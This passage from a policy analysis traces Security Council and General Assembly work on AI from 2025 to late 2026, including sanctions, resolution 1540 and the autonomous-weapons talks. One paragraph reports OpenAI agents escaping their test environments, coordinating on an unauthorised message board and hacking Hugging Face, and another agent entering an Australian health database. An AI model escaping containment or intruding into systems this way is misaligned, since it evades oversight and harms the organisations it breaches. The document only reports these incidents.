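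These proposals need less agreement than any others. Holding a meeting and inviting someone to brief are procedural matters, which take nine votes and aren't subject to a veto. In January 2022, Russia tried to stop a Council meeting about its troops near Ukraine and lost by ten votes to two. A government holding the presidency could therefore arrange Slovenia's briefing once, even if Russia objected. An informal expert group doesn't need a resolution, and some Council members formed one on climate and security in 2020.

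A permanent arrangement is harder to get because a standing request to the Secretary-General would normally require either a resolution, which could be vetoed, or a presidential statement. In 2024 one member's objection was enough to remove Switzerland's proposed annual briefing from such a statement. It is more realistic for sympathetic members to take turns raising AI during their presidencies. Latvia, which was about to join the Council, promised to bring AI forward "as an urgent issue of peace and security".

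Sierra Leone could take its proposed mapping to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, but the armies with the most to report could still decline to respond.

### Using AI in sanctions and peacekeeping

Denmark gave the most detailed account of what AI could do for the UN. Its representative described models that would process data from satellites, drones and sensors in real time to track troops, vehicles and artillery, and send automatic alerts. Staff who now wait for manual reports could then respond faster to ceasefire breaches. France also wanted the Council to explore AI in peacekeeping. Singapore suggested using it to predict trouble spots and plan patrols. The Philippines suggested using it to monitor sanctions, which Guyana said parties to conflicts were using AI to evade.

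Armies already use some of this technology. Lithuania described Sky Fortress, a Ukrainian air-defence system that combines AI with acoustic sensors to identify incoming threats and choose an inexpensive way to stop them. Ceasefire violations can be harder to identify. A drone flying towards Kyiv is plainly hostile, but moving a gun two kilometres may or may not break an agreement, so somebody still has to find out who moved it and why. If a monitoring system often raises false alarms about one side, that side may stop trusting the mission.

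The UN mission in Libya has used software to hold digital dialogues, which Rosemary DiCarlo described to the Council in 2022. A moderator puts a question online, and participants answer in their own words and then judge some of one another's answers. The software uses those judgements to estimate how the whole group would react to each answer. Even with a thousand participants, the moderator can see within minutes which ideas have wide support and where, for example, men and women disagree, which a mediator could not do that quickly through separate conversations.

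The method reaches only people who have an internet connection and are willing to discuss politics online in a country with many armed groups. Because participants choose to join, the percentages don't represent Libyans as a whole. They are also partly estimates, since nobody judges every answer. The tool could show mediators what people wanted but gave them no power over the politicians and commanders who had to agree. Libya's national elections, planned for December 2021, did not take place.

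Some governments worried about relying on AI too much. Rwanda, one of the largest suppliers of UN peacekeepers, said that using AI in peacekeeping might cause greater insecurity, given the politics of host countries and the technological gap between rich and poor ones. Austria warned of overdependence, and the Philippines wanted strong oversight. Portugal's proposal for practical guides was a modest answer to such worries. INTERPOL told the Council that it and a UN crime research institute had already produced something similar for police, a toolkit on the responsible use of AI.

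The Secretariat can write guides and test software under existing mandates without a Council vote. Larger systems need money from the General Assembly, and a mission needs the host government's cooperation to monitor its territory. The Council may also have to approve sensitive equipment, as it did in early 2013 for a trial of surveillance drones in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. A host government, or a permanent member negotiating a mission's mandate, could therefore block Denmark's plan in a particular country.

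Software can spot suspicious shipping, but it does little to enforce sanctions without experts to investigate. A veto can end those experts' work, as Russia's did for North Korea.

In a related proposal, Congo's minister for higher education, Marie-Thérèse Sombo Ayanne, called for a digital system to trace the minerals that go into AI hardware. She said that control of such minerals was one aim of the war on Congolese territory. The Council could take this up without deciding whether AI falls within its mandate, because it already has sanctions on armed groups in Congo and a panel of experts that reports on mineral smuggling. The difficulty is that someone at the mine can attach a valid digital tag to smuggled ore.

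### Proposals for new rules

Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, wanted the Council to lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and to enforce limits on the use of AI against people, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. Russia could veto such rules. Nawrocki named it as the main source of more than 100,000 hostile incidents in Poland in 2024.

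In the resumed sessions, Guatemala proposed the most far-reaching role for the Council. Its foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, said the Council could consider red lines for AI that repeatedly improves itself, copies itself without human involvement or helps people create weapons of mass destruction. The first two resemble examples from the campaign that Bengio supports, but Guatemala was asking the UN's most powerful body to draw the lines. The Council would have trouble drawing the first one because companies already use AI in AI research, so governments would have to agree on how much human involvement must remain.

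Other proposals would go to other bodies or leave the decision to individual governments.

| Proposal | Made by | Who would decide | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI in armed conflict | Poland | The Council, by resolution | Any permanent member |
| Red lines for dangerous AI | Guatemala | The Council, by resolution | Any permanent member |
| Sanctions on those who misuse AI | Lithuania | The Council or its sanctions committees | A permanent member in the Council; any member in a committee |
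| Legal reviews of weapons that use AI | Mexico | Each government | A government that declines to carry them out |
| Independent audits | Panama, Maldives | National parliaments, or states in a treaty | Governments where the developers are based |
| A UN body for AI | Cambodia | The General Assembly | A majority of states; major powers could also stay out |
| An intergovernmental process | Fiji | The General Assembly | A majority of states; major powers could also stay out |
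| AI in commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Costa Rica | The treaty's review conference, by consensus | Any country taking part |
| Communication about AI and nuclear weapons | Pakistan | Nuclear-armed states | Any of them, for its own part |

The sanctions that Lithuania proposed would use powers that the Council already has. It can freeze a person's assets and ban them from travelling, and a sanctions committee could add someone to an existing list for an attack involving AI if the conduct met that list's criteria. The main problem would be proof. Security Council Report explains that evidence of a cyberattack may be scattered across several countries, and that tracing the attack to a device may not reveal who ordered it. If an AI agent carried out the attack, it could also be unclear whether anybody intended it.

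The Maldives asked for "battlefield black boxes" to check that armies obey humanitarian law. Its minister did not describe them, but presumably they would work like flight recorders and store what a system detected, what it recommended and when a person approved it. Later that day, Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, said the speed and scale of AI recommendations might turn a commander's judgement into "simple rubber stamping". A black-box log showing hundreds of approvals, each made within seconds, would be strong evidence of this. But the army would own the log, so outsiders would need a treaty or a court order to see it.

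The reviews that Mexico proposed already have a legal basis in Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel are not parties, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Reviewing an AI system once may not be enough, because a software update can change how it behaves.

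Governments also disagreed about how strict any rules for autonomous weapons should be. The Holy See wanted an immediate moratorium on their development and use, and the ICRC wanted a treaty as soon as possible. Thailand thought non-binding guidelines were a practical first step. Israel warned against stigmatising military AI, arguing that it could help armies comply with humanitarian law.

Droege had addressed that argument the day before. She recalled that promoters had described chemical weapons as more benign than artillery during the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. States later banned both. These cases are a good reason to ask for evidence from actual wars, though they don't show that AI will turn out the same way, since guided weapons can be more precise than older bombs. Droege said the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of recent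 years had not produced better outcomes for civilians.

Pakistan wanted "strategic communication" about the use of AI with nuclear weapons, to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Two rivals might tell each other which parts of their early-warning or command systems use AI and which decisions they reserve for people. India and Pakistan already exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every January and warn each other before testing ballistic missiles. They could add AI to these arrangements without the Council's permission, but neither could easily check what the other said about its software. The debate itself was a poor start to such communication, because Pakistan took the floor again at the end of the last session and accused India, without naming it, of state-sponsored terrorism and reckless military action.

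### Resolution 1540 as a model

Morocco suggested an approach modelled on Security Council resolution 1540. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a network led by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons deal mostly with governments, and the Council wanted to stop terrorists and black-market traders as well. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every member state.

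It gives governments three main duties. They must not support non-state actors who try to make, acquire, move or use these weapons or the means of delivering them. They must pass and enforce laws against such activity, including assisting or financing it. They must also control the relevant materials by tracking and guarding them, policing borders and regulating exports. Each government writes its own laws to do this.

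Governments report on their laws and controls to a committee of all fifteen Council members, and a small group of experts records each country's measures in a standard table. The committee also connects governments that need help, for example in training customs officers, with governments that offer it. It works by consensus, does not investigate alleged violations and cannot punish anyone. More than 180 states have sent at least one report, and the committee's mandate runs until November 2032.

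A similar resolution on AI could forbid governments from giving armed groups software that lets drones find and attack targets by themselves. It could also require governments to make it a crime for such groups to build or use that software. The controls would fall largely on companies. A government might require data centres to check who rents large amounts of computing power, AI developers to protect unreleased models from theft, and exporters of drone parts to identify their buyers. The reports would show which countries had no such laws, and poorer countries could ask for help.

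Resolution 1540 already covers some of these proposals. A government violates it by knowingly assisting a group that uses a chatbot to design a nerve agent, because that group is trying to develop a chemical weapon. The resolution also covers unmanned systems specially designed to deliver such weapons. In 2016 the Council called on states to take rapid advances in science and technology into account when carrying it out. The resolution's existing committee could therefore ask governments how they deal with AI-assisted weapons development, if none of its fifteen members objected. This would be much easier than negotiating a new resolution, but it would leave out ordinary drones, cyberattacks and disinformation.

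Morocco's idea has a better chance than Poland's because it focuses on armed groups. China wanted the Council to pay attention to terrorists' use of AI, and Israel called on states to work together to keep the technology from them. Aidarous al-Zubaidi, a Yemeni vice-president, warned of an uncontrollable escalation if terrorists obtained it, and pointed to attacks on ships in the Red Sea by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Few governments would openly defend a right to arm such groups with AI. But the approach would do little about the armies that use AI most, or about Ukraine's fear that Russia will share its battlefield experience with North Korea and Iran.

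AI would also be much harder to control than nuclear material. An inspector can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. Governments could focus their controls on advanced chips, drone parts and unreleased models, but an armed group can do a lot of damage with a cheap drone and free software.

Definitions would cause a different problem. Resolution 1540 could draw on treaties and export-control lists to identify the weapons and materials it covered, but there is no agreed list of dangerous AI. The resolution also defines a non-state actor broadly, as any person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority in the activity concerned. That breadth does no harm with nuclear weapons, which no private company should own. But private companies build most advanced AI, so the same definition could cover Google and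 a university laboratory as well as a terrorist group. A resolution on AI would have to forbid particular uses rather than possession, and governments would then argue about which uses and groups it covered.

The most serious objection is that the Council would be legislating. It usually responds to a particular crisis, but resolution 1540 imposed general duties, with no end date, on countries that had done nothing wrong, most of which had no vote on the text. India and Pakistan raised this objection in 2004. Supporters replied that the danger was urgent and that a treaty would take too long. They held an open debate before the vote and wrote into the resolution that it would not override existing weapons treaties. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the resolution.

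The case for binding Council rules would be weaker for AI. In 2004 the Council was filling a gap between long-standing treaties on weapons that most countries had already given up, whereas with AI it would be writing some of the first binding global rules for a mainly civilian technology. If it followed the 2004 model, it would first have to find that AI in the hands of armed groups was a threat to the peace. Russia and the United States both sponsored resolution 1540, but either could veto a new resolution for the reasons it gave in the debate. The American objection to central control might be easier to meet, since resolution 1540 leaves each country to write its own laws and does not provide for inspectors.

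The Council could avoid being accused of legislating if its resolution only called on governments to adopt such laws. A permanent member could still veto the resolution, and governments could legally ignore it.

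## What the Council has done about AI since the debate

The September 2025 debate produced no agreed text, and South Korea had not sought one. In March 2026, Security Council Report counted the 2024 presidential statement on science as the Council's only stand-alone text on technology, and it still appears to be the only one as of December. Members have kept meeting about AI, and four of them have issued their own statement, but the Council has not set up regular reporting on the subject.

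Five elected members left the Council on 31 December 2025, including four of the ten that had named a role for it during the debate (Guyana, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and South Korea). Another four of the ten (Denmark, Greece, Panama and Somalia) leave at the end of 2026, after which only China and France will remain from that group.

### The four-country statement

Slovenia held the presidency in December 2025, and on the last day of its term it issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. According to the Stimson Center, the four governments recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security and promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". The Council ends most of its resolutions by deciding to "remain seized" of a matter, or keep it under consideration. Four members can't decide that for the other eleven, so the four governments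 promised only that they would keep paying attention themselves. That is a much looser commitment than the regular briefings Slovenia had requested in September.

The four also said that the use of AI must comply with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, and urged governments and others to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". Both passages restore ideas that members had cut from the Swiss draft in 2024. Slovenia and its partners could include them a year later because they needed nobody else's consent, so the statement doesn't show that the Council's position had changed.

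The statement takes no direct position on how to govern AI or which body should do it. The Stimson Center considers this ambiguity useful because it lets interested members follow the subject without fighting over jurisdiction. But governments that don't want the Council involved can ignore it just as easily.

It is not clear why only four members signed. They were the Council's four EU members, which often speak together there, so the number probably reflects that habit more than the level of support. Some other members would surely have refused. Russia rejected a general role for the Council, and the American speaker in September had mentioned only American law. But South Korea and Panama had already asked for more than the statement contains, and Britain had no obvious reason to object. It is unclear whether Slovenia approached any of them. A longer and more varied list of signatories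 would have helped, because all four also belong to NATO, and Russia had complained in the debate that Western states were over-represented on the Council.

That same week, on 29 December, Russia convened an Arria-formula meeting on the "uncontrolled use" of satellites in low Earth orbit, as listed in Security Council Report's *Technologies*. Ukraine's army relies heavily on commercial satellites of this kind. Russia objects to "generic" topics, but it is evidently willing to discuss a particular technology that is causing it trouble.

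### The meetings of September 2026

The Council's members returned to AI on 2 September 2026 with an informal interactive dialogue. It dealt with practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Council's president normally chairs such dialogues, so France, which had taken over the presidency the day before, probably chaired this one. Because the dialogue was closed, outsiders cannot tell whether members agreed on anything. The subject was at least a sensible choice, since governments argue less about software that helps mediators than about software that helps armies.

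Nine days later the Council met on terrorism, 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) listed militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms among the expected subjects. Members also planned to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The negotiations had reportedly been difficult, partly because members disagreed about naming particular groups and about new wording on technology. The statement could have more practical effect than a separate text on AI, because the Council already has a committee and expert staff who monitor how countries deal with terrorism.

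On 23 September, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the most important meeting of the year, a briefing on the most advanced AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Because it was not an open debate, the wider UN membership had less of a voice than at South Korea's meeting.

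Recent incidents had made the subject less theoretical. The UN's Scientific Panel had just described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, both briefed the Council that day.

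The other two briefers were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Bengio, who was briefing the Council for the second time in a year. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman said that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone".

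Bengio also proposed a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported. Altman called for common standards for measuring what models can do, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested building systems that would let governments verify what the most advanced models can do.

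The ban on biological weapons is the proposal closest to the Council's existing work, because resolution 1540 already covers part of it. The proposals on incidents would probably do more good, because governments can't discuss AI incidents sensibly if each country and company decides for itself what counts as one. The executives had an interest in how incidents are defined, because a common standard could favour the companies that helped to write it.

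France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the executives, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." Britain is a permanent member of the Council, but he planned to pursue a single set of global safety standards through the G20 instead, a group of large economies, when Britain takes over its chair in 2027, as reported by Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

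Michael Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or to constrain it with a new global structure. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In 2025 he had rejected central control but had not objected to the Council as a place to talk.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI meant first of all keeping people in control of it, and that each state should decide on its own controls. He also said that any dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. The call for dialogue between governments was awkward at a meeting where three of the four briefers ran companies. His position on national control sounded closer to Kratsios's than Polyanskiy's had a year before, when Russia emphasized universal agreements. China's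 ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security.

尚 and 谭 mention no adopted text in their account of the meeting. The Council again met under the general heading "Maintenance of international peace and security", according to a caption in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, so AI still has no agenda item of its own.

In November, France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, raised AI in the Council again (Kilani, 2026, *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle*). He said that decisions on human life, war and peace must stay under human control, and warned about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, competition for scarce natural resources and the use of AI to design ballistic missiles. He also pointed to mass drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine and Sudan. Latvia, which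 held the presidency that month, had promised during the 2025 debate to bring AI forward.

### What two research institutes recommend

Security Council Report's March 2026 study and New York University's September paper both find that Council members are increasingly aware of AI but have no regular way to deal with it. Both recommend changing existing practice before creating new institutions.

Security Council Report wants the Council to take up technology more systematically and alongside the General Assembly's work. It also wants the Council to anticipate risks, because the dangers of a new system may become fully visible only once the system is in wide use, when they may be harder to contain.

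Its main proposal is the Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security, which would keep attention on the subject and bring it into the Council's existing work. The informal group on women, peace and security is a useful precedent. It has met since 2016 to discuss particular countries, often before the Council renews a mission's mandate. A technology group could do the same for a mission facing drone attacks or fabricated videos. Its members could then write what they had learned into the mandate, though they could not make a permanent member accept the wording.

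Security Council Report also suggests that members make voluntary commitments to keep raising technology, as successive presidencies have done for women, peace and security since 2021. Such commitments suit the subject because the attention it gets depends heavily on which member holds the presidency. France and South Korea both used a September presidency to address AI, but a member may hold only one or two presidencies in a two-year term, and few have shown as much interest in AI as South Korea.

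There is good evidence that the Council works better on particular cases than on technology as a whole. In September 2024, pagers and other communication devices exploded across Lebanon on two consecutive days, killing and injuring many people. Lebanon called this a cyberattack, and the Council held a formal meeting without having to settle whether cybersecurity in general belonged to it. Russia, which normally wants cybersecurity left to the General Assembly, encouraged Lebanon to clarify what had happened and reduce the risk of escalation by using a directory of national contacts that had come out of the Assembly's talks. By January 2026, 121 states had named a contact for the directory.

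The New York University paper identifies five gaps in the Council's work and a remedy for each.

| Gap | Proposed remedy | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No regular access to technical experts | Recurring briefings on AI | Briefings depend on the presidency |
| AI often missing from work on particular countries | Include AI risks in the analysis of each conflict | Members raise technology case by case |
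| Difficulty in establishing who is responsible | Make more use of expert monitoring bodies | Sanctions panels exist, but a veto ended North Korea's |
| No clear view of when AI threatens the peace | Explain how AI relates to Article 39 | The Council has never ruled on it |
| Slow use of AI in the Council's own work | More AI tools for prevention and peace operations | Some missions are developing tools |

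The difficulty of establishing responsibility is the most interesting of these. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the UN's founders designed the Council to deal with actors whose conduct others can trace to them, whereas AI often hides who is responsible. The Australian case shows that responsibility can be hard to establish even when the source is known. Australia knew which company's agent had entered its database, but the Council has little experience with an intrusion that perhaps no government ordered and the developer may not have wanted.

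The Council can still act in such cases. In 2014 it found that Ebola threatened the peace, although a virus has no government or intentions. Article 39 requires the Council to find a threat, but not to identify someone responsible for it. The lack of a culprit matters more for how the Council responds, because a sanctions committee needs a person or an organisation whose assets it can freeze. But the Council could ask states to secure their systems, share information or help the affected country, as it asked them to send medical staff and supplies to West Africa.

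The centre also concludes that the Council has most of the machinery it needs but lacks the political will to adapt it. That is persuasive, but it is also a reason to doubt some of the centre's own remedies. A clearer view of Article 39 would need the consent of permanent members that are developing military AI and do not want to limit themselves in advance. The remedies that depend least on political will, such as recurring briefings, which need only a few willing presidencies, are the most likely to happen but would change the least.

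### Whether repeated debate creates law

The centre goes further and argues that the debates themselves contribute to customary international law when governments repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and the same ideas recur in General Assembly resolutions and the Secretary-General's reports. Customary law binds states without a treaty. It forms when states generally behave in a certain way (state practice) because they believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*). The centre expects the repetition to make some positions harder to defend and to prepare the wording of future treaties.

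The argument is sound in principle. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that official statements can be evidence of both elements. A foreign minister's speech in the Council is better evidence of what a government believes than most documents are. The Secretary-General's reports are weaker evidence because he isn't a state, though they may record what states have said.

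But the 2025 debate offers little support for a new customary rule. Pakistan spoke of "meaningful" human control and Panama of "effective" human intervention, while the Blueprint from Seoul refers to "appropriate" human involvement. A commander who approves a list of targets and later lets drones choose among them might satisfy one of these descriptions and fail another. Many of the same governments also asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments usually ask for a new ban because they think existing law doesn't contain one, so these speeches may even be evidence against a customary rule.

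The history of nuclear weapons is also discouraging. By 1996 the General Assembly had spent more than three decades passing resolutions that declared their use illegal. The International Court of Justice found in its opinion that year that the resolutions still fell short of establishing a legal belief that using the weapons was illegal, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. The Court also pointed to the continuing practice of nuclear deterrence. Military AI presents the same conflict between what states say and what they do, but outsiders can see much less of their conduct. If armies won't reveal how they use AI, nobody can show that they generally keep people in control of it.

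The political part of the centre's argument is stronger. Few governments would now openly defend a machine that decides by itself whom to kill, and if a government built one, others would quote its own speeches against it. Diplomats also save time by copying agreed phrases from one text to the next. Even so, the United States wanted the Council to help enforce norms in December 2024 and rejected global governance nine months later. Its earlier speech did not prevent that change. Kratsios has also been repeating his position, which makes the American refusal easier to defend in the same way.

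### The precedent of small arms

The Council's work on small arms shows how slowly it can move. Ministers held its first debate on them on 24 September 1999, and the Council adopted its first resolution devoted to small arms in general 14 years later, in September 2013, with Russia abstaining. At that pace, counting from the British briefing of 2023, the first resolution on AI would come in 2037.

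The Council held four formal meetings on AI between 2023 and September 2026, but it has not adopted a presidential statement on AI or asked the Secretary-General to report on it every two years. It has done both for small arms, adopting a presidential statement on the day of its first debate on the subject and requesting the reports in 2007.

In the fourteen years before the 2013 resolution, the Council still dealt with small arms through its work on particular wars. It imposed or renewed arms embargoes on Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire and armed groups in Congo. Panels of experts traced weapons by their serial numbers, studied flight records and named the dealers. Peacekeepers in Congo and Côte d'Ivoire helped to monitor the embargoes. None of this required members to agree on a general policy. The General Assembly approved the Arms Trade Treaty five months before the Council adopted its resolution,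 so the Council was following the Assembly's lead.

The Council's work on AI could develop in the same way. A sanctions panel could report which group had obtained targeting software and who had supplied it, and the Council could add the supplier to a sanctions list without a resolution on AI. The Council's longest record on technology is of this kind. Security Council Report notes that members have discussed terrorists' use of the internet since the 2000s, long before the first meeting on cybersecurity.

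Small arms are easier to trace than software, though. A rifle found in Monrovia has a serial number, while a copied program may carry no sign of its origin, so panels would probably have to trace the drones and chips that run it. Fourteen years is also a very long time in AI. The Council can act faster when an event alarms its members, as it did with resolution 1540 after the exposure of Khan's nuclear network. The escaped agents of 2026 have so far led only to a briefing.

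## What became of the debate's demands outside the Council

By early December 2026, governments had not accepted any of the binding international rules on AI that speakers had called for in South Korea's debate. They had agreed to two more years of talks on autonomous weapons, voted by large majorities to discuss military AI, and appointed scientists to study civilian AI. The United States resisted nearly all of this, and Russia much of it. The American and Chinese governments were both more willing to act at home than to accept limits through the UN.

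### Autonomous weapons: no treaty in 2026

Guterres's demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 is the easiest to check because it has a deadline. The last chance of progress that year was a week-long conference in Geneva in November, where the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide what their group of government experts, which Russia had recommended to the Council, should do next.

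The convention dates from 1980. Governments add protocols to it on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the countries that formally accept it. They can ban a weapon this way before any army deploys it on a large scale, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

Early on 21 November, negotiators agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, as Stanciuc reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026). The experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be a treaty or non-binding guidelines.

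This is a small advance. Since 2023 the experts' task had been to formulate the elements of an instrument, and now they are supposed to write the instrument itself. Their material includes a draft that would ban some systems outright and limit others, for example by restricting their targets and how long and over how large an area they may operate. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

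The ICRC's reading is better, because the parties postponed the question that had divided them for years, which was whether the rules should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That report describes Guterres's deadline as one for launching negotiations, which is easier than concluding a treaty, but governments missed it either way. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to set another deadline.

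### Who resisted a treaty, and how

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Seven governments had formally proposed opening negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. In South Korea's debate, Panama and Mexico had asked for more than general talk of responsible use. By the last hours of the conference, some of the treaty's supporters had softened their position because they feared leaving without any agreement.

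Russia fought mainly over procedure in the Geneva group. It objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers, including the European Union, and forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Delegates continued informally to get around its veto. Russia's conduct is hard to reconcile with Polyanskiy's advice to the Council to leave the subject to that group. If Russia had been concerned only about the choice of forum, it would have had good reason to let the group work.

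The Americans were more open about wanting five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Kratsios had told the Council that American law would be the standard for American military AI, and optional guidelines would not change that. The Pentagon had begun to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

Both countries had reason to resist a protocol, even though it would not bind a government that refused to accept it, because a treaty can still create problems for countries outside it. Allies that have joined may refuse to host or help build a banned weapon, and companies may not want to supply it. Whenever a country used the weapon, others would also accuse it of breaking a standard that most of the world accepts.

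According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted binding rules, as had the three countries that Reuters named. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding. The diplomats were describing other governments' positions from the opposite side of a negotiation, so their account deserves some caution.

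If they were right about South Korea, its position was awkward. Lee had warned the Council that humanity's downfall would probably come from a failure to agree on common norms. But his government had always preferred voluntary norms for military AI. South Korea faces a large hostile army across a fortified border, and its companies have developed automated sentry guns for that border. The border is also why South Korea has not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

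### Whether supporters could go elsewhere

The opposition looked weaker in New York votes than it proved to be in Geneva. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, as recorded in the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In the autumn of 2026, 163 states supported the latest version, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

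According to the summary in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the 2025 resolution asked the Geneva experts to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A government could vote for that and still oppose a treaty when the negotiations came.

Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the convention, where no single country could block the result. Canada did this in 1996, after the convention's parties failed to ban anti-personnel landmines. It invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and they finished it the next year. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions, which led to a treaty in 2008. States can also get around a veto by going to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty,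 and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by a vote.

A drawback of weapons bans is that the countries with the most weapons tend to stay out. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the one on cluster munitions. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. If these five governments joined a ban on autonomous weapons without Russia, they would give up weapons that their most likely enemy could keep. One of them, Lithuania, praised Ukraine's use of AI in air defence at the Council's debate.

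Such a treaty could still do some good. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Autonomous weapons would be harder to restrict because they are harder to identify than mines, since a software update could let the same drone strike without human approval. Two more years of talks in Geneva make sense if the experts use them to settle what armies must do to keep control of such a drone. If Russia spends that time disputing the agenda, the treaty's supporters will have a stronger argument for leaving the talks.

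Three days after the conference closed, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric raised the demand for human control at a Security Council open debate on conflict resolution and technology, according to the title of Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*.

### Military AI in the General Assembly

Most military AI falls outside the Geneva talks. The experts there have no mandate to deal with a program that sifts intelligence and recommends targets for an officer to approve, though such a program may shape a war more than a drone that attacks by itself. For this reason, the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI (A/80/78) recommended a dedicated process open to every state, as Guterres urged in the debate.

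Six weeks later, the Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament and security, gave him part of what he wanted. On 6 November 2025 it approved a new resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The resolution authorised a three-day meeting in 2026 for governments to exchange views and consider next steps, and asked the UN's disarmament office to summarise it for the Assembly that autumn. The meeting fell short of the dedicated process he had requested, but it took the subject beyond written submissions.

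The United States, which had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, voted against this one, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation said the text risked being a first step towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". A meeting and a summary are far from centralised control, but the concern about first steps had some basis. In under three years the subject had gone from a modest statement at a summit in The Hague to a UN resolution that included talks, and diplomats who arrange such talks usually hope that rules will follow. The American objection therefore applied to almost any UN discussion of military AI that might lead to further steps, and a weaker draft would not have resolved it.

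Burundi's vote is harder to explain, since its foreign minister had defended the Council's right to address AI six weeks before.

On the same day, the committee approved the first resolution on AI in the systems that nuclear-armed states use to detect an attack, reach a decision and send orders. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia opposed it. The resolution calls on nuclear-armed states to act at once to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. It also calls for states to explore the dangers of putting AI into these systems. One danger, Klare explains, is that false or corrupted data could "poison" the system and lead people to launch in error.

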